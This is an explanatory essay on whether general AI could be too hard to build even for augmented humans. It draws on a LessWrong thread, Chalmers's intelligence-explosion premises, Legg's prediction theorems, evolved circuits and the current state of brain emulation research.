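# Whether building a general AI could be too hard even for augmented humans

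## The claim, its origin and its terms

General AI is an artificial system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, a general AI could also do chemistry, draft a contract and learn an unfamiliar trade. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, similarly defines "human-level AI" as AI that can reproduce, approximately, everything a human can do. Much of the debate about such systems is over when they will arrive and what will happen afterwards, on the assumption that somebody will be able to build one.

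That assumption could be false even if general AI is physically possible, because a system that would work could still be too hard for anyone to design. The barrier claim is that building the first general AI is too hard for humans, however augmented. A few comments under a 2014 forum post contain a short version of this claim. The closest idea in academic philosophy is a possibility that David Chalmers raised in 2010, mainly to answer it.

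### Builders, difficulty and reach

Augmented humans are people whose problem-solving ability exceeds today's unaided level because of biological change, implants, organisation or software tools. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational methods, computing hardware inside the brain, and the "extended mind". In an extended mind, an ordinary brain works with an environment so sophisticated that the two together far outdo the brain alone. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds digitally enhanced copies of human brains and the use of genetic engineering to grow larger brains, with larger skulls to hold them.

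A digital copy of a person, or whole brain emulation, is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour approximately. A working emulation has the same range of abilities as the person it copies, so it is already a general AI on the definition above and can't help build the first one. Software assistants likewise count as augmentation only while they are not general AIs themselves.

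Difficulty is the research ability and effort needed to build the first general AI, and nobody will know how great it is until someone succeeds. Reach is the greatest difficulty that a given set of builders could overcome with the time and resources they will have. The barrier claim is that difficulty exceeds reach even for the most capable builders that augmentation will ever produce. Both quantities are idealisations. Research ability isn't really one number, and ten thousand competent people may solve a problem that a lone genius can't, or someone may solve it by accident. But the comparison still makes sense as shorthand, because a civilisation with a given amount of time and resources either would build general AI or wouldn't.

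Part of the effort is computation. Developers make today's leading AI systems by training neural networks, which are programs with a vast number of adjustable numbers. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts those numbers to reduce its errors. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition, and FLOPS is the number of such operations per second.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

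Suppose that the year is 3000 and no general AI exists. Any of four quite different claims could account for that:

- General AI is impossible in principle: no machine could match human performance, whoever built it.
- General AI is beyond unaided humans: people with today's brains and tools could never build it, though better-equipped people might.
- General AI is beyond humans however augmented, which is the barrier claim.
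- General AI is within reach, but a defeater stops its builders. "Defeater" is Chalmers's name for whatever stops a capacity from being used, such as war, a ban or lack of will.

General AI would refute the barrier claim as thoroughly by arriving in 2300 as by arriving in 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat better than even. He doubted that it would come soon but was fairly confident that it could be built, and those views are consistent.

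The claims also depend on different evidence. If human brains are mechanical systems, their existence is strong evidence that thinking machines are possible in principle, since any principle that ruled out such machines would have to make an exception for brains. Chalmers allows that someone could still object that nonphysical processes help to drive the brain and that nobody could reproduce them. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. The existence of brains is much less direct evidence about what people can build, because no person designed a brain.

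Chalmers divides defeaters into motivational ones, where people don't want to build the system or they prevent others from building it, and situational ones, such as disasters and shortages of resources. He admits that the line between a defeater and a lack of ability is blurry, because a shortage may stop people from using an ability or mean that they never had it. The definition of reach counts resources as part of ability, so general AI is out of reach if there is never enough energy or money to build it. A nuclear war that halts a project that would otherwise have succeeded is a defeater.

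*What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, a thread that a user called listic opened on 1 January 2014 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, shows how readily people mix these up. ("Strong AI" there means roughly what "general AI" means here.) listic was thinking of writing a science-fiction story and wanted the best available explanation for a world in which strong AI had turned out to be impossible. One early reply suggested several: secret overlords forbid it; civilisation collapses first; evolution hit on an extraordinarily unlikely combination that we can't find again; any civilisation smart enough to build strong AI is too smart to do so. Only the suggestion about evolution concerns difficulty. The others are defeaters, and would explain the absence of strong AI just as well if it were easy to build.

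Another commenter asked whether the question was about something impossible in principle or something our civilisation will never build, and was told that either would do. That is fair enough for a story, but a forecaster needs to know which is meant, because a ban, unlike a principle of physics, can end.

### The exchange about improved humans

The most important part of the thread began with the suggestion that human-level AI might require advanced tools, that those tools might require an advanced understanding, and that hardware limits in the human brain might rule out such an understanding. Somebody objected that we could get around the limits of one brain by simulating a million brains and linking their cortices with fast connections, or by using nanotechnology to link living brains in the same way. Anyone who believes in a barrier would then have to explain why no such extension of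 human ability could get past it.

The simulated version of this objection assumes too much, because it starts with a working simulation of a human brain, which would already be a general AI. The version with living brains avoids this flaw, but other commenters doubted that linking the brains would achieve much. One asked why the links would be better than email. Another argument was that if a million brains were arranged in a cube, 100 to a side, with each connected to its six neighbours, a message crossing the cube would degrade as in a game of Chinese whispers. The objector replied that a hierarchy would keep any two brains only a few steps apart. That solves the distance problem, but it leaves open whether a million minds on a good network would amount to one better mind or just a large, well-connected organisation.

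A commenter then proposed a scenario in which the smartest humans are already at a local maximum. If every possible design for a mind is a point on a landscape, with height standing for ability, a local maximum is a hilltop where every small step leads down, although a higher peak may stand somewhere else. Any modest change to these humans' brains would make them less rational. Better minds would be possible, but only with a radically different architecture, which humans wouldn't be smart enough to design. The commenter also ruled out emulation by supposing that brains depend on microscopic details, so that simplified simulations come out stupid and atom-by-atom simulations run too slowly. All of this was explicitly a premise for a story, and nobody offered evidence for it.

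The reply was that humans might be near a peak, but for survival as hunter-gatherers, which is what evolution selected our ancestors for. It never selected them for designing algorithms or minds. If height on the landscape stands for the ability to design a superintelligence rather than to survive on the savannah, the peaks are in different places. There is no reason to think that we are on one of these new peaks, so there should be room to improve us as designers.

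This is a good reply to the local-maximum idea, and the next commenter accepted it. But that commenter then imagined that genetic engineering brings the average person to 10% above Albert Einstein, and that brains of our type can't go much further without serious problems. The commenter argued that there would still be no guarantee that such people could build a general AI, because nobody can say how difficult it is until somebody does it.

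The barrier claim, in its modern form, requires that augmentation has a ceiling and that the difficulty of building a general AI lies above it. The claim can hold even if humans are not yet at their best. The evolution reply establishes that the ceiling is probably above our current ability, but not how far above, or how far the ceiling is from the ability needed to build a general AI.

The last comment, however, supports a weaker claim than it may seem to. If D is the difficulty of building general AI and R is the greatest difficulty the improved humans could overcome, then "there is no guarantee of success" means only that the probability of D > R is above zero, while "general AI is probably out of reach" means that this probability is above one half. Someone who puts it at 1% can agree with the comment and still expect the improved humans to succeed. Success is not guaranteed in any project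 that nobody has yet completed, and not knowing D is as much a reason to think it might be low as to think it might be high. Expecting failure would require some reason to think that most of the plausible values of D lie above R.

Whatever the numbers are, augmented humans also can't be more likely to fail than unaided humans. If augmentation raises reach from R₀ to R₁, it turns failure into success when D lies between the two and never turns success into failure, so P(D > R₁) can't exceed P(D > R₀). Anyone who gives augmented humans a 60% chance of failing therefore has to give unaided humans at least a 60% chance of failing, and needs to explain why today's researchers will probably fail too.

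The 10% figure gives almost no indication of what people could build, because intelligence and difficulty are on different scales and nobody knows how to convert between them. Some people infer from the near-identical design of all human brains that AI will go from the level of a dull person to that of a genius almost at once. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this inference on the grounds that similarity between brains implies very little about how hard it is to engineer the step from one level to the other. Likewise, a small step up from Einstein might add a little to what people can build, or a great deal.

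### Chalmers's premises and the obstacles to them

Chalmers was after a bigger conclusion than the arrival of general AI. He wanted to examine the argument for an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good had put forward in 1965: a machine that surpasses humans at everything will surpass them at designing machines, so it will design a better one, and so on upwards. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then sets out three premises:

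1. Unless a defeater intervenes, somebody will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.

Together the premises imply that AI++ will arrive within a few centuries unless a defeater prevents it. Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, so doubts about whether a machine could be conscious or truly understand anything don't affect the argument.

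He supports premise 1 by arguing that we will be able to emulate the brain and, separately, that humans should be able to produce by design what evolution produced without foresight. For premise 2 he relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, but ordinary reproduction is not obviously so. Neither is brain emulation, since past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Premise 3 rests on the proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

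The barrier claim contradicts premise 1. But Chalmers discusses the most relevant obstacles under structural obstacles to the whole intelligence explosion, of which there are three.

Limits in intelligence space would stop the explosion if humans were already at or near the highest intelligence possible. Chalmers replies that physics and the principles of computation may well set a maximum, but that there is little reason to think human cognition is close to it. It would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that maximum just recently. This seems right, but it doesn't count against the barrier claim, because far greater minds could be possible even if we never build one.

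Failure of takeoff means that greater intelligence is possible but humans can't create systems more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers replies mostly by pointing back to his arguments for the first two premises. He thinks there is reason, at first sight, to believe that we can emulate physical systems such as brains, and reason to believe that we can then improve on them. For particular abilities, such as programming, he thinks we are already at a point from which takeoff is possible. The reply is only as strong as those earlier arguments, which he doesn't claim are conclusive.

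Diminishing returns would set in if each generation improved on the last by less and less. In Chalmers's illustration, a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%, too little for an intelligence explosion. He considers this the most serious of the structural obstacles, but argues that small differences between designers can make enormous differences to what they design. Alan Turing's brain was similar to an average person's, he notes, but Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing of importance. He adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

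The Turing example is suggestive, but it compares one man with the average and leaves out the many people who worked on computers around him. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers conceded that these issues are hard. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions fix a minimum step between generations, so the question is whether each system can build a successor that is better by at least that much. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

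Diminishing returns among machines would set in only once a greater-than-human machine exists, but the same pattern could hold for augmentation, which makes it relevant to the barrier claim. Enhanced people might discover further enhancements, and the people who receive those might discover more. If each round adds less than the one before, their abilities approach a ceiling. Chalmers expects something like this for brains that keep a biological core, because biological processing is slow and brain architecture may impose cognitive limits. He does not consider this a great obstacle because he assumes that designers will move on to wholly non-biological systems, an assumption that believers in the barrier reject.

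Chalmers also considers the worry that gradual improvement starting from the human mind (hill-climbing) might get stuck at a local maximum. He thinks this is unlikely, because intelligence can vary along an enormous number of dimensions, and a system that can't improve along one path can usually try another. Designers can also see a promising region some distance away and go straight to it, which gradual processes can't do. He calls this "hill-leaping". He concedes that some regions may be out of reach of both processes, but thinks that together they can take us far beyond ordinary human capacities.

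The LessWrong commenter who put humans on a hilltop agreed that higher peaks exist but supposed that we are too dim to leap to one. Chalmers's reply establishes that designers do make such leaps. The remaining disagreement is over how far human designers can leap, which is the question of reach again, and to answer it Chalmers has to rely on his arguments from emulation and evolution.

### Why the barrier claim is stronger than failure of takeoff

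Chalmers's notation helps to compare the two. He writes G(x) for how much of some capacity a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest level of that capacity in any system that x can create. Here G is intelligence, h is today's human level, and only machines count as creations, which excludes children. Failure of takeoff then means that G′(us) ≤ h, so the most intelligent machine we can build is no more intelligent than we are. The barrier claim is that G′(x) < h for us and for every augmented version of us that will ever exist, so even our enhanced descendants can't build a machine as intelligent as a person today.

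The barrier claim therefore implies that takeoff fails, but takeoff could fail even if the barrier claim were false. For example, scientists might learn to copy brains faithfully into computers but never find out how to improve the copies. General AI would then exist, making the barrier claim false, but takeoff would have failed, with G′(us) = h.

The entailment depends on counting only machines as AI. Chalmers stipulates that people with brain implants count as artificial, so a person whose implants made them more intelligent than every present-day human would be an AI+ in his sense. By his definition, implants could bring about a takeoff even if nobody ever builds a general AI from scratch.

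The barrier claim is strong, but it has the advantage of not requiring a coincidence. Our capacity to create intelligence could run out anywhere below the human level, whether just short of it or far below. When discussing premise 2, Chalmers mentions an opponent who thinks this capacity runs out at just the point of creating human-level intelligence. Chalmers finds that idea not very plausible in advance, presumably in part because there is no evident reason for the limit to fall exactly there.

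But a limit below the human level conflicts directly with the support for premise 1. Someone who defends the barrier claim has to deny both that we will one day emulate a brain and that designers can match what evolution did. A defender of failure of takeoff can accept either and dispute only what happens afterward.

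## Whether builders must understand the mind they build

Anyone who defends the barrier claim has to explain why human ability would run out below the level of the human mind. The main attempt at an explanation in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* is the argument from advanced tools that began the exchange about improved humans. In full, it has four steps:

1. Building a human-level AI requires sufficiently advanced tools.
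2. Making those tools requires a sufficiently advanced understanding.
3. The human brain has fixed limits, like those of a computer's hardware, that keep it from reaching that understanding.
4. Computers don't have these limits, but nobody can program them to serve as the tools without having the understanding first.

The fourth step of the argument is that only someone who already understood the problem could make a machine capable of understanding it. If people can't hold enough in their heads to do so, then on this argument they couldn't hand the problem to a machine either.

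### What there is to understand

The word "understanding" is ambiguous. A programmer who writes a calculator can't multiply two twenty-digit numbers in her head, but she understands long multiplication, which is all the program needs. Step 2 is plausible if it means that toolmakers must understand their tools. But it creates a barrier only if it means that they must understand the mind those tools will eventually produce, which is a much stronger requirement.

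Step 3 also depends on more than a limit on what one brain can grasp. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but teams can build one because the work can be divided into pieces that different people understand. A defender of step 3 therefore has to argue that minds can't be divided this way. An engineer commenting in the thread offered a reason to think they can't. A smartphone whose controls all work alike looks simple, but it takes far more effort to design than a phone with a messy interface. Similarly, sight, hearing and memory may work together consistently only because evolution adjusted many separate mechanisms over millions of years. Human intelligence would then be a large collection of tricks, and there would be no compact theory of it.

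Another commenter had once imagined a more general obstacle, that the complexity needed for intelligence might grow much faster than an intelligent being's ability to grasp complexity. No mind, however clever, could then understand itself. The commenter thought this unlikely even at the time.

Douglas Hofstadter had raised a similar possibility in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He suggested that our brains might, by accident, be too weak to understand themselves. A giraffe's brain resembles ours in many ways, yet no giraffe will ever understand its own brain, so we can't take it for granted that we can understand ours.

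These worries are about whether a mind can understand itself, but the barrier claim is about whether augmented humans could build a mind at today's human level. Even if no mind can understand itself, a more capable mind might understand a less capable one, and our enhanced descendants would need to understand only minds like ours. The worry is therefore strongest for unaided humans, and it applies to augmented humans only if augmentation doesn't make them much more capable.

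A closely related idea is that a machine can't surpass its designer. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued against it in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). He treated problem-solving as largely a matter of selecting, from all the possible answers, one that meets the requirements. A designer can specify the requirements and leave the selecting to a machine, which can then select better than the designer could, just as a crane lifts more than its operator could. On this view, the designer has to be able to recognise a solution, or at least to build something that recognises it, but doesn't have to be able to think of it.

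In lectures on self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, John von Neumann proposed that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so, while those below it can make only simpler things. His self-reproducing machine contains a written description of itself, a constructor that follows the description, and a copier that duplicates it for the offspring. The copier works symbol by symbol without interpreting the description, and no part of the machine understands the whole. Von Neumann's argument gives no reason to think that humans are below a similar threshold for making minds, though someone who believes general AI is too hard for humans to build could still argue that they are.

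### Legg's theorem

A mathematical result appears to support step 3. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that powerful prediction programs have to be complicated and that, past a certain point, nobody can find them by proof.

A predictor is a program that reads the first n bits of a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next bit. It learns to predict a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong. Legg considers only sequences that some program can generate, and he defines a sequence's complexity K as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. The predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data.

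Suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n. Legg's first theorem is that

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. To see why, take any predictor p and write a program that runs p, looks at each guess and outputs the opposite bit. The resulting sequence defeats p at every step. But the program that generates it consists of p plus a few extra lines, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c. If p really learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, and so K(p) + c > n.

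By the second theorem, any consistent formal system that can express claims about what a predictor learns has a limit, m. For every n above m, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If there were such a proof for n = 1,000,000, a program could search through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor it was about. Apart from some fixed machinery, this program needs only the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. The program would therefore be a very short description of the predictor, which contradicts the first theorem, because that theorem implies that such a predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits. For reasonable choices of formal system, Legg puts m on the order of 1,000.

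He extends both results to agents that act to obtain rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarding. If designing a general AI meant writing a program and proving that it could learn everything up to a high level of complexity, nobody would ever succeed, augmented or not.

However, designing a general AI does not require a proof that it will always succeed. Someone may build a predictor and watch it succeed without one. Legg himself concluded that at some point the development of very general predictors must become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

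The sequences behind the theorem are also very slow to compute. Legg shows that if some program can produce the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n, then the same simple predictor learns that sequence. Any program that produces a sequence requiring a complicated predictor must therefore take at least 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many n. For the hundredth bit, 2ⁿ is already more than 10³⁰. Nobody can predict such sequences today, so a system could match human performance without predicting them either.

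A practical general AI may well still have to be complicated. The simple predictor in Legg's proof tries every program up to a certain length for an astronomical number of steps, and no real computer could run it for long. Legg notes that a version of his first theorem also holds for measures of complexity that take computing time into account. But the theorem only sets a minimum for how much information a predictor must contain, and that information doesn't have to come from the builder's head.

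### Designs that nobody understands

The developers of modern AI systems rely on this. Nobody chooses a neural network's adjustable numbers, or weights, individually. Training starts with random values. For each example, the training program measures the network's error, works out for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If w is a weight, L is the error and η is a small step size, the rule is

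w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w.

A toy network with a single weight, w = 2, multiplies its input by w. Given the input 3, it outputs 6, but the right answer is 9. The error L is the square of the difference, which is 9. The slope ∂L/∂w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so with a step size of 0.01 the weight rises by 0.18 to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and L falls to about 6.05. Repeating the step brings the weight ever closer to 3. In a large network, the same procedure adjusts billions of weights over a vast number of examples, and the trained network may be able to translate French even if the people who wrote the training program don't know any.

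Those people have to understand the rule, and computers well enough to run it, but they don't need to understand the finished network. Commenters in the thread noted more generally that people usually find the output of automated design very hard to follow, whether it is code, formulas, transistors or the weights of a network.

Their example was an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved in 1996. He used a chip whose components, called cells, can be rewired by software, and he confined the experiment to a block of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified how to wire them. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. This normally requires a clock or timing components, but Thompson provided neither.

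He began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played the tones and scored how well the output distinguished them. It then bred a new generation from the better strings by combining them and flipping a few bits at random. After a few thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly. The process had tested at most a few hundred thousand of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible designs (a number with more than 500 digits), and nobody ever had to know how a circuit could do the job.

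The circuit was also hard to explain afterwards. Some cells had no connected path to the output, so they should have had no effect on it, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It evidently relied on physical properties of that particular piece of silicon, and it didn't work as well elsewhere on the chip. The circuit worked even though nobody understood its design in advance and engineers could only partly reconstruct it later.

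Designs of this kind need not be fragile. A commenter pointed out that biological evolution has produced organisms whose parts have recognisable functions and often work even when transplanted into distantly related species. Another replied that Thompson's circuit had adapted to one chip as a fish might adapt to one lake, and mentioned the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's idea that a gene can't depend too heavily on particular partners because sex shuffles genes in each generation. Hinton imitated this in neural networks with a training method that makes each artificial neuron useful without relying on particular others, and performance improved. A designer can therefore make a search produce sturdier results without knowing what they will be.

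A defender of the barrier can answer that people still design the training setup. They choose the architecture (how the artificial neurons connect), the data and the objective (the score that training is meant to improve). Thompson likewise chose the chip, the tones and the scoring rule. If a general AI requires an architecture or an objective that no human will ever think of, training won't help.

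This is correct, but it gives up most of the original argument. Builders can test these choices too. A team that tries fifty architectures and keeps the one that performs best doesn't have to know why it works best. Experience with small networks can guide the design of large ones even when the theory is poor, much as people bred dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Builders still need to understand how to run a search and how to recognise progress.

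The main difficulty may be recognising progress. Thompson could score a circuit in moments by playing it two tones. No test shows as quickly whether a system could run a laboratory for a year, and scores do little to guide a search if they arrive late or measure the wrong thing. Chalmers acknowledged in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, including machine learning and artificial evolution, and that many of the failed predictions had not been obviously unreasonable. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. Still, he doubted that anyone would reach AI by writing the whole program directly, the only route the four-step argument clearly blocks.

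Someone who believes in the barrier can therefore still argue that the search itself requires too much computation. This claim would need separate support, either from how long evolution took to produce intelligence or from a proof that learning on this scale is intractable.

### Copying a brain

A builder might also avoid the problem by copying a mind that already exists. Chalmers argues that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and that we will be able to emulate it within centuries. The emulation would behave approximately as a human does, so it would be an AI. He concludes that AI will arrive unless something prevents it.

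Chalmers supports the middle step, the important one here, partly by pointing to scientific progress and partly by an argument from physics: a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and simulating all of a machine's microphysical processes emulates the machine. The second argument shows that emulation is possible in principle, but not how much computation it would take. One commenter in the thread noted that a computation may be possible in theory and hopeless in practice, like running Google on the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. If only an atom-by-atom simulation would do, emulation might never be practical. The case for the middle step therefore depends on the argument from progress, which in turn depends on what neuroscientists can measure and model.

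Commenters in the thread disagreed about whether copying a brain would help us understand it. One thought that evolution produces such obscure designs that we might copy a brain, and even make minor improvements to it, but never hope to understand it. Another expected the copy to make understanding possible, because scientists could experiment on a simulated brain as they have on muscle contraction or honeybee communication. This disagreement doesn't affect the claim that general AI could be too hard to build, because even the first commenter accepted that we might copy a brain without understanding it.

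Making a brain emulation requires some understanding, but at a lower level. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, breaks the work into stages.

The first is to record the living brain. Researchers measure how individual neurons fire while an animal perceives and acts, and they can switch particular neurons on or off with light to see what changes. Non-invasive scans like those hospitals use are far too coarse to measure individual neurons.

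The second is to map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

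In the third stage, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses. The simplest model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. More elaborate ones track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. The modellers fit the unknown quantities to the recordings, run the model on a computer, and compare its activity and behaviour with those of the real animal. When these differ, the modellers know they have missed something.

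Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the right outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the brain. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

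Somebody who carried out all these stages would need to know how neurons and synapses work, but not how a hundred billion neurons produce a joke or a proof. Gaining that knowledge is much more like ordinary science, in which people study small parts one at a time and write down the results for others. The argument from limited understanding is therefore much weaker here, but scientists still have to find out which biological details an emulation must include.

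### How far emulation has come

The record of brain emulation gives some reason for scepticism. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986, but no one has yet emulated the animal faithfully. In 2005 the Blue Brain Project set out to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project followed in 2013 with about €1 billion over a decade. According to the State of Brain Emulation Report's guide for readers, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than its founders expected.

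The worm also shows why a wiring diagram isn't enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals they release outside their synapses. The best current models reproduce behaviours such as zigzag crawling, but none reproduces the worm's full repertoire, which includes learning.

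The most visible recent progress has been with fruit flies. Several teams have mapped whole fly brains, and in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of one, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, that predicts which neurons respond to tastes and set off feeding. Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu is a senior scientist, has since connected such a model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the virtual fly rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was the one from 2024 and that the new link between brain and body was unreleased. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring.

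That matters because impressive behaviour is easy to get by other means. In 2026 the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system led to many videos in which virtual flies played Doom, traded cryptocurrency and sliced blocks in the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had trained on one song and couldn't play others.

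Brain mapping is much further behind in mammals. The largest piece of mouse brain for which researchers have a dense map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of those neurons. The largest such piece of human brain is also about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons in it out of roughly 16,000. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, but that seems very optimistic when nobody has mapped a whole one.

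However, mapping is getting cheaper. The cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The report's summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, projects a fall toward $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human connectome down to around $100 billion. Governments and companies have spent comparable amounts on other projects.

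Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure. No experiment on any animal has captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of its neurons at once. In mice, the best methods reach about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and they miss individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical constraints will prevent recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. A dead brain, by contrast, can be imaged for as long as mapping requires. They plan to study small animals, in which researchers can measure everything, to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then to infer the behaviour of mammalian neurons from maps alone. If that inference fails, this route to emulating human brains will fail too.

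Brain emulation looks like a young field with a great deal left to do, and perhaps 500 people in the world work directly on the goal. The Allen Institute, a brain-research organisation that contributed to the report, says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that scientists now think human brain emulation will eventually happen, though probably not for a few decades. That forecast may be optimistic, since people tend to be hopeful about projects they work on. But the barrier claim requires emulation to fail permanently, and researchers have so far found large costs and open questions but no reason it must.

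### A million linked emulations

The objector in the thread who wanted to link a million simulated brains also suggested running them at perhaps 1,000 times human speed. A single emulation would refute the barrier claim, so the number of brains matters only to whether people who had reached human-level AI could use it to go beyond that level.

With today's computers, they couldn't do it this way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that one detailed emulation in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. The main constraint is memory, because the state of the brain's synapses fills 3 to 5 million gigabytes. At a central estimate of 20,000 chips each, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026, equivalent to about 40 million H100s, could run about 2,000 emulations. A million would need 500 times as many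 chips. The author worked out these rough figures with the help of an AI model.

Speed is an even tighter limit. The simulation has to advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must synchronise after each step. At 1,000 times human speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, and a message across the network and back takes about a microsecond. The practical maximum is about five times human speed, according to the post. For comparison, a 2024 simulation of 86 billion highly simplified neurons ran on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real-time speed.

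At five times human speed, 2,000 emulations would do the work of at most 10,000 people, a large but not overwhelming research institute, and would occupy every AI chip on Earth. But the barrier claim has no deadline, so a shortage of chips in 2026 is only weak evidence for it. The post also cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOPS may be enough to match what the brain does, hundreds of times less than its own figure for a detailed emulation. If engineers find a way to leave out most of the biological detail, the same chips could run many more emulations.

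The next objection is about communication. A sceptic in the thread asked what would happen if you told the brain at the top of a hierarchy to multiply two 50-digit numbers in its head. Short-term memory depends on particular structures inside each brain that don't extend across a network, so the sceptic saw no reason why the whole assembly could even repeat the numbers back, let alone multiply them. The same person suggested giving each brain an ordinary computer and letting them collaborate as humans already do. Their communication would keep pace with their thinking, because brains that run 1,000 times faster also type emails 1,000 times faster.

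This seems right, and it means the links could achieve much less. There is no evidence that connecting cortices would merge a million people into one far more intelligent person. The proposal would produce a big organisation whose members think quickly, never need to sleep in a bed and can be copied once someone has trained them. Such an organisation could do a lot of research, but it would not necessarily have an idea that no human could have.

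The objection that any feasible simulation would lose vital microscopic detail is more serious because, if correct, it could prevent even the first emulation from working. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes how neurons respond to signals from moment to moment from how their connections change with experience. The moment-to-moment responses appear robust. Scientists have known the equations for them for decades, and patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak.

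Learning looks much more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Most existing emulations leave learning out. A human emulation without learning might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories or learn an unfamiliar trade, so it wouldn't be a general AI.

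The post suggests finding the rules of learning by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary. A million would cost about $100 million, a hundred million $5 billion to $10 billion, and ten billion $500 billion to $1 trillion.

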